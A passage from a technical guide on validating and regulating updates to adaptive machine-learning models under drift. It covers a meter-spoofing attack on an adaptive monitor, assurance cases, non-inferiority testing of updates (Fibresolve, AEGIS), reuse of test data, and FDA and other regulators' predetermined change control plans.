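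An attacker can exploit the way the model adapts. Suppose the software rejects any reading more than 3 units from its current estimate, and an attacker who controls the meter always reports a value 2 units below that estimate. With a forgetting factor of 0.95, each reading lowers the estimate by 0.1, so after 100 readings it is 10 units too low. The software rejects none of them, because the estimate it checks against has moved with the false data.

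A comparison with the fixed reference version would reveal the growing gap, and a cap on total change would stop it from growing, but neither would show whether the cause is an attack or real drift. To tell them apart, the team needs a measurement the attacker does not control, such as a manual laboratory sample or a meter on a separate network. Securing the instruments and networks is equally necessary, and official security guidance for industrial systems covers it. The fallback needs the same protection, since the proof by Damare and colleagues assumes that the monitor has accurate data on the state of the equipment.

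### Assurance cases that show what has lapsed

Each of these safeguards depends on assumptions that drift can break. An assurance case can record them next to the evidence that needs them. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that it also state which changes or observations require people to restrict the system or validate it again. For the reactor, part of the case might look like this:

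| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reactor cannot heat faster than 0.4°C per second | Simulations of the worst permitted actions | The raw material stays within the simulated range | Fastest rise observed, and analysis of each delivery |
| Cooling limits the further rise to 3°C | A test in March | Fouling has not weakened the cooling | Monthly cooling test |
| The temperature reading is within 1°C | Calibration record | The thermometer has not drifted | Difference from a second, independent thermometer |
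| Updates preserve accuracy on the original task | Certified parameter region | The parameters stay inside the region | Automatic check after each update |

Suppose the monitor records a rise of 0.5°C per second. The first claim no longer holds, and neither does the switching temperature calculated from it, but the other three claims still hold. Staff can immediately lower the switching temperature to 180 − 0.5 × 15 − 3 − 1 = 168.5°C, and add a further margin until engineers know how fast the reactor can heat. Without the table, they might have to re-examine everything or, more likely, wouldn't realise that the margin was wrong.

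*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes software for this bookkeeping. Each claim is stored with the identifier of its monitor and an estimated cost for new evidence. When a violation occurs, the software marks the claim as "Reopened". An analysis then classifies the affected claims as valid, invalid or uncertain, and people decide whether to replace the missing evidence with a new proof, a simulation or a manual review. So far, Abeywickrama and colleagues have demonstrated only the part used before deployment, on a hypothetical robot that inspects a nuclear store.

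*CUBICS* (2026) notes that monitors mostly give yes-or-no answers, which don't show how likely a failure has become. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd and Heinemann (2026) instead give each claim in a safety argument a level of confidence, which rises during periods without violations and drops promptly after a violation. They tested the method in a driving simulation, on software that detects traffic cones. Because they chose a quick response over exact probabilities, the confidence level is better used to trigger a review than to estimate risk.

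Some assumptions have no monitor. For example, a hospital may assume that its records label sepsis correctly, but no sensor will detect when that stops being true. The case should list these assumptions too, each with a named person who must recheck it by a set date.

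## Testing an update before it replaces the running version

Limits on outputs and parameters reduce the harm a bad update can do, but a team also needs evidence that the update works at least as well as the version it would replace. A higher score on validation data is weak evidence of this. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, accepted every update that scored higher on the data used to choose it, then tested the accepted updates on data set aside from the start. Across five collections of prediction tasks, 12.5% to 25.6% of the accepted updates were no better than the old model. Among those with an apparent gain of half a percentage point or less, the share was 38% to 64%.

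### From frozen candidate to full release

The team first freezes the candidate, including its parameters, the code that prepares its inputs and the alarm threshold. If the model will adapt in operation, the team freezes the updating rule and its limits instead, because the parameters will keep changing after the test. The team also writes down what counts as a pass before seeing any results.

The candidate then runs silently beside the live version, receiving the same inputs at the same time but sending its outputs only to a log. Silent running reveals faults that tests on old records can miss, such as a laboratory value that reaches the database an hour too late to be useful. It works well for forecasts, but for a controller the log shows only what the candidate would have done, not what would have happened next. Engineers therefore also need a simulator or a stage in which operators enter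 the candidate's settings by hand, as they did at Yokkaichi. In a hospital, when staff prevent an event after a live alert, the alert counts as a false alarm by the live version, which makes the candidate look better by comparison.

Next, the team compares both versions on the same cases, first overall and then in important subgroups, such as each ward, each product grade or the coldest days. If the candidate passes, the team releases it in stages, for example on one ward, then on a quarter of the wards, then everywhere. During the staged release, the team can see how people respond to the new version, which it can't do while the version runs silently.

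A short first stage catches only common faults. If the new version fails badly for one patient in 500, a stage of 300 patients has a 55% chance of missing the problem, and a stage of 1,500 patients has a 5% chance. Each stage also has to last longer than the label delay, or the team will expand the release before it knows how the previous stage went. Larger and longer stages add to the pipeline time L, so the outdated model stays in use longer. A team facing fast drift may reasonably accept a shorter first stage if a bad output does little harm and someone can reverse the release within minutes.

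The last requirement is a tested rollback to the old version. The team keeps the old parameters and the input code, thresholds and stored state they need, and practises the switch before the first stage. A new version that changes a database format can make the old one unusable. After the release, the old version should keep running silently so that the team can continue the comparison and check whether it is still safe to return to. If drift has made it unsafe, the team needs the fallback instead.

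### What a non-inferiority test asks

Many worthwhile updates aren't more accurate on every measure. A team might want a candidate because it can handle a new sensor, and only need to know that it isn't meaningfully worse elsewhere. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes the standard test for this. Let d be the candidate's performance minus the reference version's, and let Δ be the non-inferiority margin, the largest loss the team will accept. The test starts by assuming that the candidate is unacceptably worse (d ≤ −Δ). The candidate passes only if the data make that assumption implausible, which in practice means the lower end of a confidence interval for d is above −Δ.

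Teams can easily make the mistake of releasing a candidate because they found no significant harm. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) gives an example in which the candidate is actually 0.20 worse, the tolerance is 0.05 and the estimate has a standard error of 0.10.

| Rule for releasing the candidate | Chance of releasing this bad candidate |
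|---|---|
| The estimated loss is within the tolerance | 6.7% |
| The data do not show a loss beyond the tolerance | 55.8% |
| The data rule out a loss beyond the tolerance (non-inferiority) | 0.08% |

Under the second rule, an update passes more easily when the test is small, because small tests give wide intervals, and a wide interval rarely excludes anything. Statisticians also usually widen their intervals when they test many subgroups at once, which makes a harmful update easier to release under this rule.

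### The Fibresolve update

Fibresolve is software that examines chest CT scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs that doctors find hard to distinguish from about 200 others. Its maker, IMVARIA, updated it under a PCCP. Version 1 used the scan alone. Version 2 adds a second neural network that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, a measure of how much air the patient can breathe out. If any of these three values is missing, version 1 still gives the answer.

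*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The margin, set in advance in the change protocol, was 10 percentage points.

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% (34 of 83) | 44.6% (37 of 83) | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
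| Specificity | 86.6% (188 of 217) | 88.0% (191 of 217) | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Both intervals lie well above −10, so version 2 passed. Both also include zero, so the study doesn't show that version 2 is better. The two versions gave different answers for only ten patients. Version 2 was right about eight of them and version 1 about two, which could be due to chance.

A margin of 10 points is wide for a test that catches 41% of cases, because it would allow a version that catches only 31% and misses about a quarter of the patients the software now finds. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues derived the margin from the lower end of the confidence interval for version 1's performance, which reflects how uncertain the original study was. By that logic, a smaller original study would have justified an even wider margin. The margin should instead be based on a judgement about how many missed diagnoses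 are tolerable.

The margin did not affect this result, because the intervals would also have passed with a margin of 2 points. It matters more for the next update tested under the same rule. If there are 83 positive cases and the two versions disagree on 8% of them, a candidate that truly misses five more patients in every hundred than the running version would have about an even chance of passing.

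The number of positive cases limits the subgroup results even more. Among patients whose lung function was still good, both versions caught only 11.8% of cases. A candidate can be non-inferior in such a group and still be nearly useless. Both versions gave version 1's answer for the 29 of 300 patients who lacked the breathing measurement, which slightly shrinks any difference between the versions.

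IMVARIA had also validated version 1 on these 300 patients. None of them were in the training data, and reusing them once gives a clean comparison of the two versions, but reuse becomes riskier with every further update. The study is reasonable evidence that the update did not make the model much worse on a known set of patients. It doesn't show how version 2 performs in today's clinics, because the records date from 2005 to 2018. Some of the study's authors work for IMVARIA, and outsiders cannot easily repeat the test because the model's full design and the patient data are not public.

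### What a strict test costs

Suppose a hospital wants a margin of 3 points of sensitivity rather than 10. Sensitivity depends only on patients who have the condition, and the comparison depends only on those for whom the two versions disagree. If the versions disagree on a share q of n positive cases and are equally good overall, the estimated difference has a standard error of √(q/n). The margin has to cover 1.645 standard errors to keep the chance of passing an unacceptable candidate at 5%, and another 0.842 to give an equally good candidate an 80% chance of passing. This gives

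n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · q / Δ² = 6.18 · q / Δ².

With 8% disagreement and a 3-point margin, n = 6.18 × 0.08 / 0.03², or about 550 positive cases. If 2% of patients have the condition, the hospital needs about 27,500 patients. At 400 patients a month, that would take almost six years, and the candidate would be out of date by then. A 10-point margin needs only about 50 positive cases, or 2,500 patients, which is partly why wide margins are popular.

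Running both versions on the same patients takes about one-eighth as many positive cases as giving each version its own patients, which would take about 4,400 in total if both caught 80% of cases. Smaller updates also need fewer cases to test. A candidate that disagrees with the old version on only 2% of positive cases can be tested on about 140 positive cases, which is another reason to change as little of the model as possible. Hospitals can pool their cases or draw extra positive cases from older records, though those records may predate the drift.

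The problem is worse for subgroups, because a group with a tenth of the 550 positive cases has only 55, enough to rule out a loss of about 9.5 points but not 3. If the hospital requires a separate pass for each of five groups, and a good candidate has an 80% chance of passing each test, it passes all five only about a third of the time. The hospital therefore has to choose a few groups in advance, set wider margins for the small ones, and keep monitoring those groups after release. It should also count patients rather than scores, because a sepsis model that scores a patient every 15 minutes produces 96 scores a day that are far from independent.

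A grid operator can finish the test much sooner because every day supplies a labelled case. Suppose the difference between two forecasts' daily average errors has a standard deviation of 40 MW, and the operator will accept an increase of up to 15 MW in average error. The same formula, with 40² in place of q, gives 6.18 × 40² / 15², or about 44 days. The test needs somewhat more days if good and bad days come in runs. Because this period covers at most one season, the operator should also test the candidate on data from past winters and heatwaves.

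### How a model declines while passing every test

A non-inferiority test allows a small loss with each update, and these losses add up. If each version is 2 points worse than the one before, every update can correctly pass a test with a 3-point margin, yet the fifth update is 10 points worse than the original. Drug researchers call this bio-creep. Chance errors also accumulate. If a team tests 12 unacceptable candidates a year, each with a 5% chance of passing, it has up to a 46% chance of approving at least one.

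*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) reports simulations of several approval rules with a margin of 5 points for both sensitivity and specificity. In one simulation, a manufacturer kept proposing models that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. In another, the proposals improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of getting worse and ten of getting better. The table gives the average sensitivity of the version in use at the end.

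| What each candidate had to match | Steady decline | Rise, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| The last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every approved version so far | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% |

When each candidate was compared only with its predecessor, sensitivity fell by 7 points over about nine approvals, more than the margin was supposed to allow, and specificity fell by almost as much. Comparing candidates with a fixed reference version stopped this decline. This worked less well in the second simulation, where the original model was poor, because later versions could lose much of what they had gained and still match it. Requiring a candidate to match every approved version worked in both situations, although it delayed the adoption of large improvements.

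The guarantee behind that stricter rule depends on the ranking of the models staying fairly stable. When Feng and colleagues (2019) varied which model was better from one period to the next, the rule approved some bad updates, and average sensitivity was about 69%, compared with 71% for never updating. This is a serious weakness for anyone updating a model because of drift. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses the harder problem of controlling such errors when the data shift. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

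Drift can also make a fixed reference version perform worse over time. Suppose the reference caught 80% of cases at release and now catches 70%. A candidate that catches 68% would pass a non-inferiority test with a 3-point margin, though nobody would have approved it originally. The team therefore also needs to set a minimum catch rate. It should also run the reference version and the candidate on the same recent cases. If it compares the candidate with a score recorded years ago, it can't tell whether a lower score comes from a worse model or harder cases.

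### Why test data wear out

Test data become less useful each time a team uses them, even if nobody trains on them, because developers use what they learn from each pass or failure to design the next update.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated an extreme case in which the starting model was already the best possible, so all 50 proposed changes would make it worse. The developer saw only whether each change had passed a test on the same 100 cases, and made further changes in the same direction whenever one passed. Each test had a nominal error rate of 10%, but the process approved at least one inferior model 75% of the time. By the end, the tests indicated that the AUROC had risen by at least 0.02, but it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

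The simplest protection is to test every update on fresh data, which silent running supplies as outcomes arrive. Where positive cases are too rare for that, a team can reuse a test set but apply a stricter standard. One method divides the permitted error among every sequence of passes and failures that could occur. For 15 updates there are 32,767 possible tests, each with such a small share of the permitted error that hardly any update passes. Feng and colleagues (2022) relax this by passing a successful candidate's share to later ones and by allowing for the similarity between successive models. In a simulation where most of 15 refits were real improvements, an average of two passed under the simple division and 5.5 under their best method, which still kept error within the intended limit. That method requires the developer to specify an updating plan in advance. All these ways of reusing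 a test set require that the developer learn only whether a candidate passed, not its score.

Sunaryono covers the narrower case of a team that must choose and judge one update with the labelled data it already has. The method divides the data into three parts, chooses a candidate on two and judges it on the third, then repeats this with the parts swapped. It accepts the update only if the lower end of the interval for the combined gain exceeds a preset minimum. This cut the share of false improvements to at most 1.7%. On 12 clinical tasks, the share fell from 20% to zero. The final check used data from the same sources, so these results don't cover drift that begins after the test.

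### AEGIS and its separate alarm

A team that updates a model regularly has to repeat these judgements and may want to automate some of them. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes software that separately assesses whether the candidate is fit for release and whether the version already in use is still safe.

AEGIS runs its checks on the candidate in order and stops at the first that applies. It returns REJECT if performance is below a safety floor, CLINICAL REVIEW if performance is close to the floor or has dropped too far below a fixed reference score, CONDITIONAL APPROVAL if the inputs have drifted moderately, and APPROVE otherwise. Conditional approval means release with extra monitoring. AEGIS also raises a separate ALARM if the running version performs badly on the newest data or if those data have drifted severely.

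Afdideh and colleagues tested updates this way on a sepsis classifier, using records from 20,336 patients at one hospital and reserving 4,067 of those patients as a permanent test set. The first version's sensitivity, 0.723, served as the reference. The minimum acceptable sensitivity was 0.65, and a drop of more than 0.015 from the reference required review. They measured drift as the share of input variables whose distribution had changed significantly. The first six rounds used ordinary data and ended in approval. Later rounds included deliberate disturbances.

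| Round | Disturbance | Candidate's sensitivity | Drift score | Decision | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Another hospital's records mixed into the training data | 0.702 | 0.00 | CLINICAL REVIEW | No |
| 8 | Extreme rescaling of the inputs for 100 patients | 0.697 | 1.00 | APPROVE | Yes |
| 10 | Corrupted labels and inputs in 25,000 records | 0.428 | 1.00 | REJECT | Yes |

The alarm is useful in cases like round 10, when the candidate was unusable and the running version was failing on the new data. Simply keeping the old version would have been wrong, and a hospital would have needed to provide ordinary care without either model. The candidate missed more than half of the sepsis cases at its threshold, but its AUROC was still 0.912, so a team that tested only how well it ranked patients would have noticed little.

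The round 8 decision is harder to defend. The candidate's sensitivity was lower than in round 7, but AEGIS approved it because the alarm suspends the comparison with the reference so that a failing model can be replaced quickly. However, rescaled inputs look more like a fault in the data feed than a change in the patients, and the approval was based on the old test set, which doesn't show that the candidate would work on the rescaled data. Repairing the feed would have been a better response.

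The trial also added every batch to the training data, whether or not the candidate model was accepted, so after round 10 the next candidate would also have been trained on the corrupted records.

Most of the decisions followed the first of the three rules compared earlier, which uses single estimates rather than intervals. When Afdideh and colleagues resampled the test data, they reached the same decision for round 7 only 59% of the time. They recommend non-inferiority tests with intervals when a hospital has fewer than about 500 cases.

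They also tested the drift score on real differences between two hospitals. The AUROC for telling the second hospital's batches from the first's was 0.82 with batches of 25 patients, 0.99 with 50 and 1.00 with 100 or more. But at the preset threshold of 0.30, the software flagged none of the second hospital's batches of 100 patients, despite the perfect ranking. It flagged 11% of the batches of 200 and all of those of 500. It raised no false alarms, so a small hospital could probably use a lower threshold.

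AEGIS demonstrates decision rules but doesn't provide evidence about patients. Its designers created most of the disturbances in the sepsis trial to produce particular decisions, so those rounds show that the rules work as written, but not that they would catch an unplanned problem. The drift score covers only inputs, so it can't detect concept drift.

A second trial, on software that outlines brain tumours in scans, used real differences between groups of patients and exposed a weakness of fixed test data. From round 8 to round 12, AEGIS rejected every candidate because each scored below the last released version's 0.742 on the permanent test set. In round 11, the candidate scored 0.707 on that set but 0.931 on the newest scans. The candidates may have been adapting to a new kind of patient while performing somewhat worse on the old kind. A person has to decide whether that is acceptable,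 because it depends on which patients the hospital will see.

### Checking that only the declared part changed

Before any outcomes arrive, a team can learn from silent running by looking at where the two versions disagree. Suppose a hospital updates its deterioration model for a new geriatric ward. The hospital can declare that alarm decisions should change only in that ward, and count every changed decision elsewhere as leakage. Usama and Qadir (2026) turned this idea into a statistical certificate in *Where Did the Update Go?*. The developer has to commit to the declared region before training, because a region chosen afterwards could be drawn to fit whatever changed.

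If the first 451 cases outside the region show no changed decisions, the team can state with 95% confidence that leakage is below 2%. If the team fixes the 2% limit in advance, it can use a more powerful test that needs only 172 such cases. An update with a true leakage of 1% typically needs about 2,300 cases with the first method and 1,100 with the second. Both methods remain valid however often the team checks the results. In a simulation, recomputing an ordinary confidence interval after every five cases wrongly certified 33% of updates whose leakage was right at the limit, instead of the intended 5%.

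Usama and Qadir tested language models, mainly on multiple-choice questions, and found that updates changed many answers outside the subject being trained. Training one model on medical questions changed 22.1% of its medical answers and 9.9% of its answers on other subjects. Accuracy on those other subjects rose by 1.1 points, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed a problem. None of the updates trained in this standard way met even a 5% limit on changes outside the target subject. Most met it when training included a penalty for departing from the old version's decisions on unlabelled questions. Depending on its strength, the penalty reduced the medical update's changes on other subjects to between 1.4% and 3.3% of answers, but it also removed part of a small gain on medical questions.

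Leakage also builds up from one update to the next. After four standard updates, two models had changed 19.0% and 41.1% of their decisions outside all the declared regions, compared with 4.3% and 5.8% with the penalty. The certified limits also add up, so after 20 updates with a 5% limit each, the combined limit is 100% and no longer guarantees anything.

The method doesn't yet work for open-ended text, because merely processing questions in different batches changed the substance of 11% to 21% of an unchanged model's chat responses. Load forecasts and risk scores are much easier to compare, but nobody has shown how much updates to the models that produce them change outputs they weren't meant to change, and results from language models may not apply to them. An average can also hide a badly affected group. One update changed only 5.3% of decisions outside the region it targeted, but changed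 about 90% of the answers to one set of closely related questions.

The certificate's main advantage for a hospital is speed, since a few hundred unlabelled cases are far easier to collect than outcomes for 27,500 patients. But it can't replace the outcome test, because a 2% limit allows 200 changed decisions among 10,000 patients outside the declared ward. If 2% of those 10,000 patients have the condition, an update could reverse the decision for all 200 of them and stay within the limit.

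## Getting planned updates to medical devices approved in advance

Even when tests show that an update is fit for release, the maker of a medical device may need a regulator's permission to release it. In the United States, the maker assesses each change and can make minor ones without the FDA's permission if it keeps a record of them. A change that affects the intended use, or that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, generally needs a new submission to the FDA. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, makers of the highest-risk devices, which need full premarket approval, usually file a supplement to their original application. Makers of most other devices that need review file a 510(k), which argues that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

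Retraining can easily count as a significant change, because the new version may miss patients the old one would have caught. Each retraining cycle then ends with a wait for the regulator, which adds to the pipeline time L. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) moves that review to the original application for the device, where the maker describes its future changes and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can later carry out those changes without seeking approval again.

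### The legal basis

Congress put PCCPs into law in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A change that would normally need a supplement or a new 510(k) does not need one if it is consistent with a plan the FDA has approved or cleared. Section 515C covers all types of device, not only those that use AI.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), finalised on 4 December 2024, explains how to write a plan for an AI device. The agency reissued the guidance on 18 August 2025, according to National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). The FDA's summary of the reissued guidance lists the same three parts as the 2024 version. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that the reissued guidance does not give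 blanket permission for autonomous learning or unrestricted model replacement.

This kind of guidance is not binding, and no maker has to have a plan. But a maker that has one must follow it. If it releases a significant change without doing so, the device is generally "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seize it or go to court to stop its sale. A maker usually needs a new submission to revise a plan or to add one to a device already on the market.

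### What goes into a plan

The plan begins with a description of modifications. FDA recommends limiting these to a few specific changes that the maker can test. The changes may improve measured performance by retraining on new data, let the device accept new sources of input, or adapt it to a subgroup of the patients it already covers. No change may take the device outside its intended use.

The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and release it. It also lists any triggers for retraining, such as a fixed date, a certain amount of new data or observed drift. The maker has to keep test data away from the developers, and if it plans to reuse that data, it should explain how it will stop the developers from learning too much from the results. The maker compares each new version with both the original device and the last modified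 version, to guard against the slow decline that Feng and colleagues simulated.

The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change. It also covers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect if the maker carries out all of them. For example, retraining the model and replacing the blood analyser might each be safe alone, but doing both might shift the alarm rate.

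### An example plan for a hospital risk model

Suppose a company sells a model that warns nurses when an adult patient on a general ward is likely to deteriorate within 24 hours. The original version catches 80% of these patients. A much shortened plan might look like this, with invented figures:

| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Recalibrate the predicted risks up to four times a year. Retrain the coefficients once a year on the same inputs. Accept results from new blood analysers that meet a stated accuracy. |
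| What stays fixed | The patients covered, the 24-hour warning period, the definition of deterioration and the list of inputs. |
| Test data | At least 550 patients who deteriorated, from ten or more hospitals, all admitted after the training period. |
| Acceptance criteria | The data rule out a loss of more than 3 points of sensitivity against both the original and the running version. Sensitivity is at least 75%. There are at most 12 alarms per 100 patients. The average predicted risk is within a tenth of the observed rate. The data rule out a loss of more than 10 points among patients over 80. |
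| Failure rule | If a candidate misses any criterion, the company records the failure and does not release it. If the running version also falls below 75%, the company tells hospitals within a day to stop relying on the alarm. |
| User notice | Two weeks before release, hospitals receive the version number, the reason for the change, the test results and the expected number of alarms. The instructions change on the day of release. |
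| Impact assessment | The main risks are missed patients, too many alarms and poor performance in small groups. Staged release and a tested rollback reduce them. |

The 550 cases come from the earlier calculation for a 3-point margin. If 5% of patients deteriorate, the company needs records from 11,000 patients. Ten hospitals with 400 patients a month each would supply these in under three months, while one such hospital would need more than two years. This kind of plan therefore suits a company with many customers much better than a hospital acting alone.

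The failure rule goes further than the FDA's recommendation, which covers only the candidate. The agency recommends that the plan state that the maker will record an unresolvable failure and will not release the change. The maker may repeat the test if it finds a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a corrupted file, but it can't keep testing until a candidate passes. AEGIS has a separate alarm because blocking a bad candidate leaves the old version in use, and that version may be failing too.

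Whether a later update falls inside the plan depends both on what changes and on how the company tests it:

| Update | Inside the plan? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibration lowers all predicted risks, and the new version meets every criterion | Yes | The plan lists the change, and the company followed the protocol |
| The model accepts results from a new analyser of the stated accuracy and meets every criterion | Yes | The input is a new source of the same measurement |
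| A retrained version catches more patients overall, but may have lost 12 points among patients over 80 | No | It fails a criterion, so the company can't release it |
| A retrained version meets the figures, but the company used a new definition of deterioration | No | The plan lists the change, but the company did not follow the protocol |
| The retrained model can also warn 48 hours ahead, and the company wants to advertise this | No | The plan does not cover the new claim |
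| The company wants to sell the model for children's wards | No | The patients differ from those the FDA considered |

Several of these rows follow hypothetical cases in the FDA's guidance. In one, the plan for software that recommends ventilator settings allows retraining for patients with a particular condition. The maker retrains the software but has to use a different reference standard (the method for deciding the right answer), so the maker needs a new submission. This restriction is serious because hospitals change how they define and record illnesses. A plan could list an expected change of definition, but few companies could specify the test for a definition that doctors have not yet agreed on.

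### Automatic and local updates

A plan also has to state who or what makes each change. In a manual update, a person provides input, reviews the result or decides whether to release it. In an automatic update, which the FDA also calls continuous learning, the software changes the model by itself. Updates can be global, where every customer receives the same version, or local, where the model changes differently at each hospital or for each patient.

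Updates are manual and global if the company in the example retrains once a year and sends the result to every hospital after a review, and automatic and local if each hospital's copy recalibrates itself every Sunday night. A bad local update harms fewer patients than a bad global one, which affects every hospital at once. But the company can test a global update on data from all the hospitals, while each hospital has few outcomes for testing a local one. With local updates, 50 hospitals could also be running 50 different models after a year, and the company would have to know which version produced each alarm. Local updates can still be worthwhile, because hospitals using the same sepsis model needed very different alarm thresholds.

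The FDA accepts applications for automatic updates. It suggests that the maker limit what the software may change and recommends discussing the plan with the agency before applying. In the example, the company might let the software adjust only the intercept, cap the total adjustment at a stated amount, and pause updates when a hospital has too few recent outcomes.

It is hard to tell from public information whether the FDA has authorised a plan for fully automatic learning. In the FDA webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), an official confirmed, when asked, that the guidance covers continuously learning devices, but nobody named an authorised example. Afdideh and colleagues write that marketed devices are generally locked after authorisation, and that even changes within an authorised scope require controlled validation. IMVARIA's plan for Fibresolve, for instance, covered changes to a locked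 model. The iLet insulin pump is a precedent for adaptation within a fixed rule, but not for software that retrains and replaces its own model.

### How many devices have a plan

Few makers have used the option so far. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had an authorised plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The first plan dates from the third quarter of 2023. Companies with different levels of experience obtained plans, which suggests that the process is open to more than specialists. Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and conclude that some barriers remain unidentified.

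The extra work is probably one barrier, since a company has to design tests for changes it may never make, and this can delay the launch. Some companies may also rarely make changes large enough to need a submission, so a plan would spare them few or no submissions. The 5.4% therefore does not mean that the other 95% of devices are badly maintained.

*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found that 34 of the 870 radiology devices on the FDA's AI list, or about 4%, had such plans as of April 2026. The FDA cleared 22 of the 34 in 2025, so use is growing. Most planned changes involved retraining on new data, making the device compatible with more equipment or improving the algorithm.

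The public can see only part of these plans. Among the 43 plans in the study by Dabek and colleagues, the public documents listed the planned changes for 90%, described the protocol for 83% and mentioned a plan to notify users for 74%. In the radiology review, the documents averaged 5 out of 8 for completeness, and some scored 0. For 9 of the 34 devices, the FDA's database did not match the device's summary. None of the public summaries included continuous performance monitoring or a predefined level of drift that would trigger retraining.

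A plan may have triggers for updates even if its public summary mentions none. The FDA asks makers to describe triggers and monitoring in the confidential application. Its suggested contents for the public documents include the planned changes, test methods, performance requirements and how users will learn of a change, but not triggers or monitoring results. A hospital that wants to buy such a device should therefore ask the maker what would trigger an update, how long the update would take, and who checks performance in the meantime. The hospital needs those answers to apply the decision rule for whether the schedule is fast enough.

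### Why injury reports miss a slow decline

Regulators also need to find out when a device on the market gets worse. The FDA has a database of adverse events connected with devices, such as deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. Afdideh and colleagues point out that it cannot capture a gradual loss of accuracy, because that is not a reportable event.

Suppose the model in the example covers 10,000 patients, of whom 500 deteriorate. At 80% sensitivity, it misses 100 of them. If drift lowers the sensitivity to 70%, it misses 150. The 50 additional misses look just like the 100 expected ones, so no nurse or doctor has reason to report a fault. Even if staff reported all 150, the regulator could detect the drop only if it also knew how many patients had deteriorated. If the 150 reports came from 15,000 patients, of whom 750 deteriorated, the sensitivity would still be 80%.

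A small number of reports is therefore weak evidence that a model still works. Hospitals can calculate an error rate only by matching predictions with outcomes for all patients, including those for whom nobody noticed an error. A PCCP can help because, in its guidance, the FDA asks how the maker will track misdiagnoses that do not meet the criteria for an adverse event. But few devices have a PCCP, and the results need not be made public.

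### Principles shared by regulators

A company that sells the same model in several countries may need permission to update it in each of them. In 2023 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) agreed five guiding principles for PCCPs in machine-learning devices. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a wider group of national regulators, has since published a fuller version for all medical device software, known as N90. According to IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), a good plan is:

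- focused and bounded, with specific changes that stay within the original intended use
- risk-based, so that the maker's risk management shapes the plan from design to release
- evidence-based, with evidence throughout the device's life that it remains safe and effective and that the benefits outweigh the risks
- transparent to users about performance before and after each change
- designed for the product's whole life, with new data and users' experience feeding into it

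N90 uses the same three parts as the FDA, though its term for the protocol is "change plan". Acceptance criteria should be quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk and clinically meaningful. Fibresolve's 10-point margin would be hard to defend as clinically meaningful.

IMDRF also acknowledges that applications with plans take longer to prepare and are harder to review, and that some regulators have to meet the same deadline whether or not an application includes a plan. It suggests that a maker worried about a late launch could leave the plan out of the first application and add it with the first significant change. It also warns that some countries may not permit local changes and that others do not accept PCCPs. N90 has no legal force, so a company could still have a change authorised in one country and waiting for review in another.

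### China, the European Union and the United Kingdom

China requires a medical device's algorithm to be locked, so the device cannot learn in use. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* (Liu and Yu, 2026) explains the rules of the country's regulator, the National Medical Products Administration (NMPA). A change to the algorithm itself normally counts as major and needs a new review. Retraining the same algorithm on new data counts as major if the difference in performance from the last registered version is statistically significant. Otherwise, the maker can handle the update within its own quality system.

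This gives Chinese makers some room for routine retraining without a plan, but statistical significance is a flawed dividing line because it depends on the size of the test as well as the size of the change. Suppose a new version loses 2 points of sensitivity and disagrees with the old one on 8% of positive cases. With 200 positive cases, the loss is about one standard error and would usually count as minor. With 2,000, it is more than three standard errors and counts as major. A maker that tests on more cases is more likely to need a review. A real improvement can also trigger one. With a non-inferiority margin, a larger test would not make a review more likely.

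In the European Union, a significant change can require a new conformity assessment, the procedure in which a notified body examines most higher-risk devices. Baker McKenzie's *AI as a medical device* (2023) asks how the maker of a continuously training model could ever be certain that a change is not significant. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that many makers avoid the question by selling a static model. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed adding predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) to medical device law, which would match an option already in the EU AI Act. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree, and Freyer and colleagues expect adoption in 2027 or 2028.

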